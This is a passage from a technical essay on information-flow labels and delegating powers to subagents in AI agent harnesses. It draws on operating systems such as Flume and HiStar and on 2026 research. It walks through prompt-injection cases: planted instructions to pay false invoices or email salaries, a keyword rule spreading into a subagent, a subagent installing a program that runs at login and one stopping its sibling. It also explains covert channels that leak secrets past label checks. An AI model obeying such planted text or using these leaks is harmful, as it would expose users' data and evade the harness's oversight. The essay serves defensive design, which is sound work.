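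One helper gives the observer one bit. If the observer can create *n* helpers, it can learn *n* bits in each round, so the leak grows with the number of children a process may create. Asbestos makes this worse because it has a very lightweight kind of child, the event process, which is a context inside an ordinary process with its own labels and private memory, like the per-user parts of the web server's workers. Krohn and Tromer conclude that the leak on Asbestos could carry kilobits per second.

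Efstathopoulos and colleagues had already described a version of the leak and considered it inherent in any system that checks changing labels as programs run. They argued that event processes help limit the leak because they reduce the number of labels available for signalling at any one time. Krohn, who worked on both Asbestos and Flume, later argued the opposite with Tromer, because event processes are so quick to create. The Asbestos tests fit Krohn and Tromer's view better, since the web server kept as many as 10,000 event processes, each with its own isolated memory. Limiting process creation would slow the leak in either case but not stop it.

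Receive labels restrict the leak further. A helper is useful for leaking only if it is untainted and has permission to become tainted. If a category uses level 3, most processes lack that permission, and an unexpected message cannot taint them. The Asbestos web server relies on this by letting each worker accept only its own user's taint. The database sends each row as a separate message, so a worker receives its user's rows and cannot tell how many others the kernel dropped. Efstathopoulos and colleagues warn that letting workers accept several users' taints would open a leak through the workers' labels. Asbestos can therefore avoid most of the problem, but only by rarely letting labels float.

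In Flume, the helper must choose its label before it receives anything. If it adds the tag, it can receive the tainted process's message but cannot report to the observer. Without the tag, it can report but never receives the message. Its report therefore cannot depend on the secret. HiStar introduced this solution, and Flume adopted it with simpler labels.

A floating system could remove the signal, much as Denning's solution does, by tainting every process that could have received a message, whether or not one arrived. But any process with permission to receive payroll data would then be tainted from the start. Its label would no longer float, and the helper would no longer have a choice.

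### What the proof for Flume covers

One failed attack doesn't rule out similar leaks in Flume, so Krohn and Tromer set out to prove that its rules prevent all of them. They prove a property called noninterference. One group of processes does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can observe.

Noninterference in Flume concerns any secrecy tag *t* that every process may add but only certain processes may remove. If two possible histories of the system look the same to processes without *t*, and differ only in what processes with *t* did, then the processes without *t* must be able to observe exactly the same behaviour after either history. The comparison covers only histories in which the processes that own t⁻, the capability to remove *t*, act identically, because those processes exist to release information. The property therefore allows a secret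 to reach a process without *t* through one of them, but by no other route.

Krohn and Tromer prove that the Flume model has this property with probability at least 1 − 2^−ε, where the administrator chooses ε. The chance of failure comes from the random identifiers for processes and tags. The proof goes through the system calls one at a time and holds for any programs the users run, including malicious ones. The same reasoning covers integrity.

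The result applies to a mathematical model of Flume, not to the 30,000 lines of code that implement it, and Krohn and Tromer wrote the proof by hand without having a computer check it. The model leaves out the hardware and assumes that untainted processes cannot measure time. Krohn and Tromer conjecture that if these processes can measure time, the result still holds for some ways of scheduling processes but not for others.

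The proof's most important assumption for agents is that processes communicate only through the kernel's designated system calls. Within the proof's limits, a careful implementation of Flume's rules may avoid leaking information through labels, but careful implementation cannot remove the leak from a system with Asbestos's rules, because the rules themselves allow it.

### Messages between agents

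Under the rule from Costa and colleagues, an agent has a floating label, which rises when a tainted tool result enters its transcript. This causes little trouble for a single agent, but a harness that applied the same rule to messages between agents would have the leak that Krohn and Tromer describe. An assistant labelled {payroll} could message some of its untainted subagents and not others. The harness would then block web access for the subagents that received a message, and an outsider who could see which ones had stopped using the web would learn one bit from each. The leak would be much slower than in Asbestos, because creating a subagent takes far longer than creating an event process, but ten subagents would be enough to reveal a salary to the nearest hundred dollars.

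A harness can prevent this by requiring each subagent to choose its label before it receives any messages from tainted agents. The choice may come from the harness's settings or from the subagent's own model through a tool call. Letting the model choose is safe for secrecy, even if an attacker has influenced it. A planted instruction could make the subagent take on an unnecessary taint and lose access to the web, but it could not release a secret.

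Under this rule, the subagent can't use the web to answer the assistant's question about a second currency. If the subagent stays at {}, the harness drops the question, and the assistant does not find out. If the subagent adds *payroll*, it receives the question but can no longer contact the website. The assistant still has to ask in advance or get help from an agent that can remove the payroll taint. Floating labels would not help, because the question itself would taint the subagent, which would find out only when its web request failed.

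These rules apply only to channels that the harness monitors. Agents often share a folder, a code repository or a store of downloaded software. If the assistant writes a salary into a shared file and the harness does not label the file, an untainted subagent can read it and keep the label {}. Neither agent's label then shows where the salary went. Such a channel can exist even if nobody designed it, since any resource that one agent can change and another can observe may serve as one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's account of the Hugging Face incident, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

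Flume's designers expected to miss some channels. When a process has a channel that Flume cannot yet monitor, Flume gives the process the same fixed, empty endpoint as a network connection. In effect, Flume treats the process as able to send its data out of the system at any moment, so the process cannot take on a secrecy tag that it has no right to remove. Flume's developers can relax this restriction for a particular channel once they learn how to monitor it.

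A harness could adopt the same default. Suppose the payroll assistant can install software from a store that other agents also use, and the harness does not label what passes through the store. The harness should then treat the store like the public web and refuse to open the payroll file while the assistant has access to the store. This only works for shared resources that the harness's designers know about. To guard against the others, the harness has to run each agent in an environment where it can reach only what the designers have explicitly allowed.

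## Which powers a child receives

To limit what a subagent can reach, a harness has to decide which of the parent's powers to give it. The operating-system rule for powers runs in the opposite direction to the rule for taint. A child may not start with less taint than its parent, unless the parent has the right to remove the difference, and it may not start with more power:

L(parent) ⊑ L(child) and powers(child) ⊆ powers(parent).

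Taints restrict what a process may do, while powers expand it. If a parent could remove a taint from its child or give it a power the parent lacks, it could use the child to do what it may not do itself. Adding a taint or withholding a power doesn't create this risk, so a child may have more taints than its parent but not more powers.

HiStar enforces both rules with one inequality, L(T) ⊑ L(T′) for parent T and child T′, because a thread's label records both its taint and the categories it owns. A parent at level 1 in Bob's category cannot start a child at ⋆, the owner level, because ⋆ is below 1. A parent that owns the category can start a child as an owner, as an untainted non-owner, or with Bob's taint.

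### Passing on the right to remove a taint

In all three systems, the process that creates a category gets the declassification privilege for it. The systems differ in how that process can share the privilege.

An Asbestos process with the privilege has level ⋆ in its send label, and a child it forks inherits the ⋆. The process can also give the privilege to an existing process by "decontamination", attaching a label D_S to a message to lower the receiver's send label. In each category, the kernel sets the receiver's level to the lower of its current level and the level in D_S. If D_S has *payroll* at level 1, the receiver loses its payroll taint but gains no lasting right. If D_S has *payroll* at ⋆, the receiver becomes an owner. A second label, D_R, can raise the limit on the taint the receiver may accept. The kernel allows these changes only in categories where the sender is at ⋆.

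Efstathopoulos and colleagues argue that sharing the privilege does not fundamentally change where information can go, since the owner could have untainted the data and forwarded it anyway. They are right about what the system permits, but each new owner is another program the user has to trust. Sharing is also hard to reverse, because only the process that holds a ⋆ can remove it from its own send label.

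A HiStar thread that creates a category owns it, gets a clearance of 3 in it, and can grant ownership to other threads. Separately, clearance lets a thread take on taint. Any thread may lower its clearance as far as its current label, but may raise it only in categories it owns. A parent can therefore give a child high clearance without ownership, which lets the child read secrets but not release them.

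Flume makes the same separation with t⁺ and t⁻, the rights to add and remove a tag t. The sensitive capability is t⁻ for a secrecy tag and t⁺ for an integrity tag, since adding an integrity tag endorses the process's current state as trustworthy. A process may send capabilities to any process it can communicate with, and it may give up any capability that the system does not grant to everyone. A parent can give its child only capabilities that the parent itself holds.

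### Starting a child without the privilege

A parent that owns a category can start a child without that privilege, because giving up a power is always safe for everyone else. In Flume, however, the parent has to ask for this, because a child copies its parent's label and capabilities by default. Copying is cautious for taint but risky for powers. Bob's shell therefore starts his untrusted editor with the taint {b} and without b⁻. Under the defaults, the editor would start with the shell's empty label and both capabilities for b, and could read Bob's files and pass them to an untainted process without breaking any rule.

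A parent can also give a child only some of the powers a job needs. Krohn and colleagues describe Bob using a program to find a time to meet Alice. Bob starts it with the taint {a, b}, for Alice's calendar and his own, and gives it b⁻. The program reads both calendars, removes b and writes some possible times to a file labelled {a}. It cannot remove a, because Bob never had a⁻ to give it, so only Alice can release the file.

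A parent can also give a child a power but block its dangerous uses by adding a taint that the child cannot remove. In HiStar, a small program called *wrap* does this when it starts a virus scanner. In the labels that Zeldovich and colleagues give, the scanner owns the category that protects Bob's files from reading, so it can remove Bob's taint. But *wrap* first creates a new category, v, and starts the scanner at level 3 in v without ownership. Only *wrap* can remove the v taint, so the scanner still cannot send anything to the network. The scanner also cannot alter Bob's files, because they are less tainted in v than it is.

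In Flume, a new process gets no more power than the process that asked for it, except when it is started through a "setlabel" file. This file contains a command and a secret token that Flume will exchange for a capability. A process whose labels would allow it to read the file may ask Flume to run the command, and Flume gives the capability to the new process without showing the caller the token. This is useful for a declassifier, a program that reads data its caller may not release and releases a suitable part of it. The extra power comes from the person who set up the file and chose the command. That person can also set a minimum integrity and a maximum secrecy for callers, which limits how far a caller can mislead the program and which secrets the program can release.

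### Confused deputies

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its power for someone who lacks that power. Suppose an Asbestos process may write files for both Alice and Bob. If every message it sent carried all its credentials, Alice could send it a request that made it overwrite one of Bob's files, and the file server would accept the write. Asbestos therefore requires the process to state which credentials to use for each write. The process states only Alice's credentials when it handles her request.

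This works for a program that tracks whose request it is handling. But a language model has the user's instructions and an attacker's text in the same transcript, and the attacker may persuade it to use the wrong credentials. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as the confused deputy problem with a model as the deputy.

A subagent that inherits all its parent's powers can easily become a confused deputy. Suppose the payroll assistant creates a subagent to read the supplier's web page and gives it all the assistant's powers. An attacker who has no access to the company's account has put an instruction on the page to pay a false invoice. The subagent can make the payment because it inherited access to the account, which it didn't need for reading the page.

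Many agents still work this way. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports tests of command-line agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. In all 45 runs, across nine combinations of program and permission mode, a subagent could write files outside its assigned folder exactly when its parent could. These agents follow the rule that a child may not have more power than its parent, but they do not give it less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing an agent's authority at every delegation and rechecking it at each sensitive action, since a request from another agent does not prove that anyone authorized it.

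### Grants that only narrow

L3M is a harness written in Lean 4, a programming language whose compiler can also check mathematical proofs. Each agent has a grant, which lists its powers, such as the network hosts it may contact and whether it may create children. To create a child, a parent requests a grant for it. The harness looks up the parent's grant in a ledger and creates the child only if the requested powers fall within that grant. If the request is too broad, the harness refuses it rather than narrowing it, so any child it creates has every power the parent requested. The child also borrows "fuel", an allowance of model calls, from what remains in its parent's account.

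When the child starts, the harness creates a token for each power in the grant. Every operation on files, the network or other resources requires a token, and the harness offers the model only the tools whose tokens the child holds. A planted instruction can change which operations the model attempts, but it cannot create the tokens they require.

Lean has checked proofs of several properties of this code:

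- A child's grant at creation never exceeds its parent's.
- No agent can issue a grant to itself.
- The harness creates tokens only for powers in the grant.
- When a parent lends fuel to a batch of children, the loans and the parent's remaining fuel together never exceed the parent's limit.

Eisenach and colleagues also prove that, across the whole spawn tree, every descendant's grant lies within the first agent's grant plus each ancestor's own branches and mail rights. They prove that the first agent's grant alone is not a sufficient limit, because a child receives access to its parent's own branches in the code repository, which the parent's stored grant does not list. A grandchild can still have powers that its parent lacks, because a grandparent can issue it a new grant directly, and the harness compares that grant only with the grandparent's. The proof stops applying once a human changes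 a grant, since the human may grant anything.

These results cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the checks work together safely. They also rely on the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and some C code. To prevent anyone from forging tokens, they rely on automatic checks of the source code. Their argument about confinement excludes agents with the widest grant, which includes an unrestricted command shell.

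Narrow grants reduce what an agent can get done. Eisenach and colleagues ran L3M with Claude Opus 5 on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with three attempts at each. They compared agents that had a shell with agents that had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or whose reach was restricted by a token. The share of tasks solved at least once fell from 41.7% with the shell to 27.0% without it, and the number of successful attempts fell from 34 to 18. The size of the loss is uncertain, because L3M's developers had not yet tuned their harness and Claude Code solved 59.5% with its permission checks off. A subagent with one small job would probably lose less than an agent completing a whole task.

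### Grants that travel

L3M can look up a parent's grant because its agents share a ledger, but an agent that deals with other organizations needs to carry proof of its powers. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed credential called an Agent Identity Card, which identifies an agent and sets out the most it may ever do. A parent can request a card for a child with some or all of its own permissions. The trusted software that keeps the parent's signing key checks that the child's permissions are a subset of the parent's and that the chain of delegations is not too long. The child gets its own key and a card signed with the parent's key. The child's card expires no later than the parent's, and revoking the parent's card also invalidates the cards of all its descendants. Asbestos has no such way to withdraw a ⋆ from a process that has received it.

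When agents A and B work together, their session can use at most the permissions they share, S(A) ∩ S(B). This prevents a weak agent from borrowing a strong agent's powers, which is one form of the confused deputy problem. It does not help against a web page, which has no card listing permissions to compare. It also seems to rule out declassifiers, whose purpose is to do something their callers may not do.

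InterSAGE is a proposal, and Zou and colleagues leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later papers. In their security argument, they assume that the registry that certifies agents and the software that keeps the agents' keys are trustworthy.

An agent may also have one-off approvals, such as permission to send a particular email. In *APPA*, a parent's pending approvals lapse at the fork, so the child does not receive them. Each approval covers one exact tool call in one branch of the spawn tree, so the parent cannot use its child's approvals either.

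### What narrowing leaves open

Suppose the payroll assistant has read the salaries and creates a subagent whose only tool fetches web pages. The subagent cannot open the payroll file, send email or pay anyone, so its powers are much narrower than the assistant's. But the assistant can write a salary into the task prompt, and the subagent can put it in a web request. A check on powers would allow this, because the assistant may read the file and the subagent may use the web, so only the inherited label {payroll} stops the request.

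*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) acknowledges this limit in a design for organizations that share data. The data's owner limits what a partner's subagents may obtain, but the partner's main agent can look up an item itself and paste it into a subagent's prompt. Eisenach and colleagues likewise warn that "bounded authority is not secrecy", since an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish. They have designed labels for L3M that would pass a sender's taint to the receiver with each message, but the current version does not include them.

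L3M can limit how much leaks by splitting a job between two agents. A private agent can read a company's source code but has no network access. A researcher can search the web but cannot see the code, and the two communicate only by mail. Let S be the code, M all the mail that the private agent sends, E everything the researcher sends out and Z the public information involved. If the mail always has a fixed length of k bytes, then

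I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

Here I(S; E | Z) is the amount of information that the researcher's output reveals about the code, and H(M | Z) is the most that the mail can contain. The researcher cannot reveal more about the code than it received in the mail, however many pages it fetches. A 100-byte question therefore leaks at most 800 bits. The bound fails if the agents have another channel, such as the timing of their messages. L3M does not yet enforce the bound. It would protect a large codebase well but would do little to protect a salary, which fits into three bytes.

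A child with full powers can do harm even if it starts with a clean label. Suppose that, before reading the payroll file, the assistant creates a subagent with the label {} and all of the assistant's powers, and sends it to the supplier's page. The subagent has no secret to leak at first, but an attacker can plant an instruction on the page to open the payroll file, email the salaries to the attacker and pay a false invoice. A harness without labels would stop neither the email nor the payment. A harness that tracks secrecy taints the subagent when it opens the file, and then blocks the email. The payment reveals no salary, so stopping it also requires an integrity rule.

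Withholding the powers avoids both problems. In another arrangement that Eisenach and colleagues describe, a small program fetches an untrusted page and gives it to a subagent with no access to project files or the network. The page may still hijack the subagent, but the subagent can then do little except give a wrong answer, which the program restricts to "yes", "no" or "unclear".

The parent does not always know in advance which powers will become dangerous. Asbestos can take a power away from a process when it receives untrusted information. A process can hold the right to act for a user at level 0, which is below the default of 1. When it receives a message from a process without that right, its level rises and it can no longer act for the user. If a harness treated the right to pay invoices this way, a subagent could make payments until it read the supplier's page, so it could not read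 an invoice there and then pay it. The assistant would need one subagent to read the invoice and another to pay it, with a trusted check on the amount passed between them.

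## Copying the parent's history into a subagent

A subagent starts with the information in its transcript and can use it only as its powers allow. A harness can copy the parent's whole transcript, pass on selected parts, or start a new one with only a task prompt and some standing instructions. This choice affects how well the subagent works, how much it costs to run, and whether instructions planted in the parent's transcript reach it.

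Copying the parent's transcript into a subagent limits which labels are safe for the subagent, though it does not by itself pass on the parent's label. If the payroll assistant's transcript contains salaries, a subagent with a copy can read them, so its label must include *payroll*. An empty label can be unsafe even for a subagent with a new transcript, because the task prompt can also contain a salary.

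Giving a subagent a new transcript is still useful in a harness that has no labels. Suppose an assistant that nobody has attacked asks a subagent to look up the exchange rate. If the subagent has a copy of the assistant's transcript, which contains the salaries, an instruction planted on the website it opens could make it send them to an attacker. A subagent that starts with only a one-line task prompt has no salaries to send. This protects against an attacker who reaches the subagent, but not against one who already controls the assistant.

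### What agent products pass on

Anthropic documents both methods for Claude Code. As of November 2026, an ordinary subagent starts with a new transcript. It contains a system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the task prompt, the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the code repository's state, and any skills (reusable instructions) listed in the subagent's definition. It does not contain the parent's conversation or the files the parent has read.

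The exception is a fork, which has the same system prompt, tools, model and message history as its parent. Anthropic recommends a fork when a new subagent would need too much background, or when the user wants to try several approaches from the same starting point. For work that needs the parent's context, a fork is also cheaper than a new subagent, because its first request reuses stored processing of the text it shares with the parent.

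Forks became more common during 2026. In April, users had to turn them on in the settings, according to *Claude Code forked subagents inherit the parent session context* (2026). Fork mode became the default in interactive terminal sessions in August, according to a user's reference page, Mythos' *Claude Code Forked Sub-Agents*. Anthropic later made it the default elsewhere. Fork mode lets the model start a fork without a request from the user, though not every subagent becomes a fork. The parent model therefore often decides how much of its history a subagent receives. This choice also affects which tools the subagent has, since a fork gets exactly its parent's tools, while Claude Code removes some tools from other subagents.

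OpenAI's *Subagents* (May 2026) covers permissions in Codex, its programming agent, but not the transcript. A child inherits the parent's sandbox policy, which limits the files and network connections it can use, and any permission changes the user made during the session, even if the child's definition sets different defaults. An independent blog post from the same month, *Detached Subagent Patterns for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), adds that Codex children inherit the parent's context window, the text available to its model. Vaughan considers this useful for parallel exploration but unsuitable for tasks that outlast the parent's session. He describes community tools that run each subagent as a separate process with its own context.

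OpenAI uses a different arrangement in its Responses API, the interface through which developers' software calls its models. The November 2026 documentation for a test version of its multi-agent feature describes subagents that each receive a bounded task and keep their own context, but share all the tools in the developer's request. A subagent therefore has all its parent's tools, even though its context may contain little about the parent's work.

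Both companies also give reasons to keep transcripts apart, though these concern the quality of the work rather than secrecy. OpenAI, in a companion page also titled *Subagents*, warns that test logs and exploration notes can bury useful information in the main conversation and make the session less reliable. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users who want an unbiased evaluation to request a subagent that has not seen the earlier discussion.

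Anthropic's and OpenAI's instructions for subagents cover transcripts, tools and permissions, but not labels. Microsoft's Agent Framework has a documented way to track labels, which follows FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues designed. Kravchenko and colleagues used it to build the systems they compared with APPA.

### A copied transcript with a copied label

An APPA label is a pair L = (R, t). R is the set of people who may read the information, and t is a trust level, such as *trusted* or *suspicious*. R therefore handles secrecy and t handles integrity. In the notation used so far,

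(R1, t1) ⊑ (R2, t2) exactly when R2 ⊆ R1 and t2 ≤ t1,

and the join of the two labels is (R1 ∩ R2, min(t1, t2)). A set of readers works in the opposite direction to a set of taints, because a label becomes more restricted as its set of readers shrinks.

For example, suppose the company's payroll staff are Ana and Ben, and Sam works for the supplier:

| Event | Label of what the assistant reads | Assistant's label afterwards |
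|---|---|---|
| Start | | ({Ana, Ben, Sam}, trusted) |
| Reads the payroll file | ({Ana, Ben}, trusted) | ({Ana, Ben}, trusted) |
| Reads the supplier's page | ({Ana, Ben, Sam}, suspicious) | ({Ana, Ben}, suspicious) |

After the assistant reads the payroll file, the harness refuses to send an email to Sam because he is no longer a permitted reader. After the assistant reads the supplier's page, the harness also refuses any payment that requires trusted information. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a label can become stricter at most |U| + |T| − 1 times, where |U| is the number of possible readers and |T| is the number of trust levels. Here the limit is four, since the label can lose three readers and one level of trust.

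This format records less than a set of taints does. If the payroll and medical files have the same permitted readers, the label cannot show which of them an agent has read. This doesn't affect a check on an email's recipient, but it would make it hard to apply a right to remove only the payroll taint. APPA doesn't use such rights. It relies on one-off approvals, which leave the label unchanged.

Many tools return results that nobody has labelled. APPA records the source of such a result as unknown and lets the agent continue. If a later check depends on the missing label, a registered program called a cast assigns one. The label cannot be more permissive than a limit set in advance. If there is no suitable cast, the check fails.

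APPA also calculates, before each tool call, the label the agent would have afterwards. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' test scenarios, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. The agent's label before the call would permit the email, but its label after the read would not, so APPA blocks the call before the tool reads anything. If a call only reads, the agent can accept the stricter label or create a child branch to do the reading.

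The child branch starts with a copy of the transcript up to that point and with exactly its parent's label:

L(child) = L(parent).

Kravchenko and colleagues justify their rule with the laundering argument. The rule is stricter than those in HiStar and Flume, which let a child have more taint than its parent, but it matches the one in Krohn and Tromer's simplified model of Flume.

After the fork, whatever the child reads changes only the child's label. The payroll assistant could therefore have a child read the supplier's page and keep its own label at ({Ana, Ben}, trusted) while the child works. The child inherits any taints the assistant already has, so a child forked to look up the exchange rate still cannot use the web.

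APPA's checks on tool calls can run in a gateway between an agent and its tools. Forking also requires control over what goes into each model's transcript, which the harness or a proxy that handles requests to the model can provide. Claude Code already copies the transcript when it forks, so a harness like it would mainly need to add a label and copy that too.

Kravchenko, the corresponding author, is affiliated with Archestra, which has a commercial interest in this kind of product. This is a reason to be cautious about APPA's test results, but not about the fork rule, which Krohn and Tromer reached independently and analyzed in more depth.

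### Planted instructions in copied memory

If an attacker has planted an instruction in the parent's transcript, a full copy carries it into the child. *When Child Inherits*, from May 2026, studies how this can spread through a spawn tree. It defines three modes of inheritance, in which a child receives all of its parent's memory, a selected part, or none. Memory here includes the transcript and any notes the agent can access. If m(a) is the parent's memory, m(b) is the child's, and σ(a, b) is the part the parent selects, the isolation rule is:

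- full inheritance: m(b) ⊆ m(a)
- partial inheritance: m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) ⊆ m(a)
- no inheritance: m(b) = ∅

If every new agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory, an instruction planted in the first agent's memory reaches every descendant. With partial inheritance, the instruction reaches a child only if it is in the part the parent selects.

This rule protects less than a label does. It controls which parts of the parent's memory a child receives, but not what the parent writes in the task prompt, so the parent can still pass a salary to a child in the "none" mode.

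The paper identifies four kinds of failure:

- A child receives more of its parent's memory than its task requires.
- A child can use tools that its role does not require.
- Parent and child continue with different versions of the facts after the spawn.
- A child can stop another child of the same parent, although only the parent or the first agent should be able to.

The tests used version 3.13 of OpenClaw in a container, with command-line access and a Discord chat server. In the memory test, the main agent received a rule to read out a file whenever a message contained a keyword. It then created a subagent to tell jokes about history. The subagent read out the file when a user sent it the keyword. In other tests, a subagent ran a disguised program and set it to start at every login, and another stopped its sibling when a user told it to.

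The failures also occurred with models from five other companies, which suggests that the framework is at least partly responsible. But these demonstrations didn't measure how often each failure happens.

Two other frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, give each subagent a prompt written for its role instead of a full copy of the parent's memory. According to the paper, this limits the spread of planted instructions, but neither framework formally restricts tools by role or keeps parent and child up to date with each other.

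OpenClaw's documentation conflicts with the paper's claim that a subagent started as a session receives its parent's chat history. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* (2026), from January, lists keeping subagents "isolated by default" among its main goals, with a separate session for each one, and the documentation had the same goal in May. OpenClaw has also offered an option to copy the current transcript to a single subagent, which would have little purpose if all subagents received it anyway.

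The keyword test does not settle the disagreement, because the main agent could have passed on the rule in the task prompt or a shared file rather than in a copied transcript. The paper notes that OpenClaw gives children some of the parent's instruction files, and that the model chooses whether to keep information in the chat history, a database or a text file. The subagent also read the file's updated contents, which the paper treats as evidence of "live" inheritance, but it opened the file itself and would have seen the new contents in any case. The test does show that an instruction can pass from an agent to a subagent with an unrelated job. To find out how, someone would have to examine the subagent's starting transcript.

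To prevent the failures involving tools and siblings, the paper proposes a registry that fixes each child's powers when the child starts and never gives it more than its parent has. For memory, it proposes dividing what the parent holds into segments, labeling each by sensitivity, and giving a child only the segments its role permits.

The difficulty is labelling the segments. If the payroll assistant writes a note about the supplier after reading the salaries, the note needs the payroll taint even if it never mentions the salaries. The paper leaves the accuracy of these labels to future work.

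### Outdated information after the spawn

A copied transcript stops matching the parent's as soon as either agent continues. If the user corrects an instruction in the parent's conversation after the spawn, the child still has the old one. If someone finds a planted instruction and deletes it from the parent's transcript, it remains in the child's.

*When Child Inherits* proposes a shared log in which the framework records every change or withdrawal of information. Before acting on inherited information, a child checks the log for a later entry withdrawing it. The paper demonstrates a slightly different problem, in which the main agent read a shared file that described a resource as safe, a subagent changed the file, and the main agent then recorded the resource as verified. This could happen between two agents that had inherited nothing from each other, so it does not show whether a child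 would act on an outdated transcript.

Some products let a parent correct its child directly. A Claude Code subagent treats a later message from the agent that started it as part of its task, and an agent can message or interrupt another in OpenAI's Responses API. Both methods rely on the parent to notice that the child needs correcting. The outdated statement also stays in the child's transcript alongside the correction.

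Labels make corrections harder. Once the payroll assistant has read the salaries, it cannot correct an untainted exchange-rate subagent or ask it about a second currency.

The proposed log has the same problem. If a tainted parent could withdraw entries that untainted children can read, it could encode a salary in its choice of which ones to withdraw. The harness could prevent this by giving each withdrawal the parent's current label, but that would hide the withdrawal from untainted children created earlier, which are the most likely to have outdated information.

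Sometimes the correction does not have to come from the parent. If the user changes the currency, the harness can send the user's message directly to both agents, and the message keeps its own label instead of taking the assistant's. The harness can also give a subagent a time limit at the start, after which the subagent must stop and discard its instructions. Neither method helps if the assistant discovers the mistake by reading the payroll file, because the correction then depends on a secret.

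### How outdated conclusions affect a child's answer

*The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) measures what happens when a child inherits a conclusion that its parent has since replaced. In one task, the child sees purchases of $40 and $30 for groceries, and $50, $25 and $40 for dining. It has to choose the category with the highest total, which is dining. The parent's outdated note lists groceries as the highest, which was true before the later dining purchases, and the parent's current note lists dining.

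They compared three ways of creating the child. With *evidence only*, the child sees only the purchases. With a *curated handoff*, it also sees the current note. With a *full copy*, it sees both of these and up to 32 copies of the outdated note. The purchases are always enough to work out the right answer, so if a child does worse with a full copy than with evidence only, missing information can't be the reason.

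The models came from the Qwen3 family and ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This is how they did on adding and counting tasks with four possible answers, when the full copy contained 32 outdated notes:

| Model size | Accuracy with evidence only | Change with curated handoff | Change with full copy | Chose the outdated answer with full copy |
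|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | +29 points | 0 points | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | +31 points | −19 points | 51% |
| 4 billion | 82% | +18 points | +15 points | 3% |
| 8 billion | 85% | +15 points | +13 points | 2% |
| 14 billion | 80% | +20 points | +20 points | 0% |

Averaged over the four smaller models, accuracy was 71.5% with evidence only, 94.8% with a curated handoff and 73.7% with a full copy. Although the averages for evidence only and a full copy are similar, the effect of a full copy varied widely between models. It helped the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, because they used the current note and mostly ignored the outdated ones. The 0.6-billion model gained about as much from the current note as it lost to the outdated ones. The 1.7-billion model gained 31 points from the current note but lost 50 to the outdated ones, for a net loss of 19. Hu and Ramachandran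 use the term "danger band" for the range of models that lose accuracy overall.

The extra length of the transcript does not explain the loss. When the outdated notes were replaced with neutral text of the same length, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 33 points higher than with evidence only. Letting this model reason before it answered did not help.

The order of the notes mattered. In a smaller test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 15 points when the outdated notes came last but gained 14 when they came first. In an ordinary transcript, an outdated conclusion comes before its correction, so copying the whole transcript in order may do less harm than the main results suggest. Hu and Ramachandran argue that the order in their main tests represents a parent that keeps rewriting a summary of its current state and passes that summary on.

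In another version, the parent wrote the notes itself. It drew a conclusion from some of the purchases, received the rest and then corrected its conclusion. In the 30 cases where a 1.7-billion-parameter parent did this, the child lost 26 points with a full copy of the parent's history. In the equivalent cases, the 4-billion and 8-billion children gained 13 and 14 points.

The larger models need the current note to resist outdated ones. Without it, all four models in this test (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) followed the outdated note in 69% to 97% of cases. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%, even though it could still see all the purchases. A child is in a similar position when its parent corrects a conclusion after the spawn. The child has the old conclusion but not the correction, and new evidence may not be enough to change its answer. However, the test repeated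 the outdated note 32 times, far more than most transcripts would.

These models are much smaller than those in current agent products, so the size of the danger band is weak evidence of how Claude Code or Codex would perform. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, no model did significantly worse with a full copy than with only the evidence. A curated handoff still beat a full copy on both sets, but by smaller margins of 10 and 7 points.

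### Who selects the history

In Hu and Ramachandran's curated handoff, they knew which conclusion was current, always included it and always left out the outdated one. They describe the result as an upper bound. In a real system, the parent usually selects what to pass on when it writes the task prompt, and it may treat an outdated conclusion as current. If it passes on only that conclusion, it recreates the condition in which every model they tested did badly. The experiment supports using a short, accurate handoff, but it doesn't show how often a parent can produce one.

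The choice of selector also matters for labels, because a handoff that is brief, correct and free of planted instructions can still contain a salary. Neither Hu and Ramachandran nor *When Child Inherits* tested the effect on labels. Hu and Ramachandran measured whether the child chose the right answer, and the child's score would be the same whether its label was {payroll} or {}. *When Child Inherits* tracked planted instructions, not secrets that a label should have kept from leaving.

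A parent can reveal a secret through its choice of which public notes to pass on. If the payroll assistant decides which of ten public notes about exchange rates to include, its selection can convey ten bits, enough to encode a salary. The subagent therefore needs the label {payroll} even if every note it receives is public. The harness can safely omit that label only if someone with the right to remove it approves the handoff, or if something the salaries could not have influenced selects the notes.

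## When a child can start clean

A tainted agent can have an untainted subagent if everything that shapes the subagent comes from somewhere else. The subagent's starting label has to cover its starting state, its inputs and the decision to create it:

L(starting state) ⊔ L(inputs) ⊔ L(decision) ⊑ L(child).

The starting state is whatever the system gives every child of that kind, such as a program and its initial memory. The inputs are what this particular child receives, such as a command line or a task prompt. The decision covers whether and when to create children, and how many. Unless someone with the right privilege intervenes, a child can start with the label {} only if all three have that label. This means the child must descend from a clean ancestor, and nothing tainted may have chosen or written its inputs.

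When a process forks, the parent supplies all three, so the condition amounts to the usual rule that a child inherits its parent's label. A child can start cleaner than its parent only when all three come from a less tainted source.

### One isolated context per user

The event process in Asbestos is a child of this kind. Efstathopoulos and colleagues designed it for servers that handle many users. If an ordinary worker program handled Alice's request and then Bob's, its label would become {Alice, Bob}, and the network program would not send its replies to either of them. The worker could have the right to remove both taints, but then a single bug could expose everyone's data. The server could also fork a process for each user, but the operating system would then need memory and processor time for thousands of processes.

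An event process borrows the program and memory of an ordinary process, the base process:

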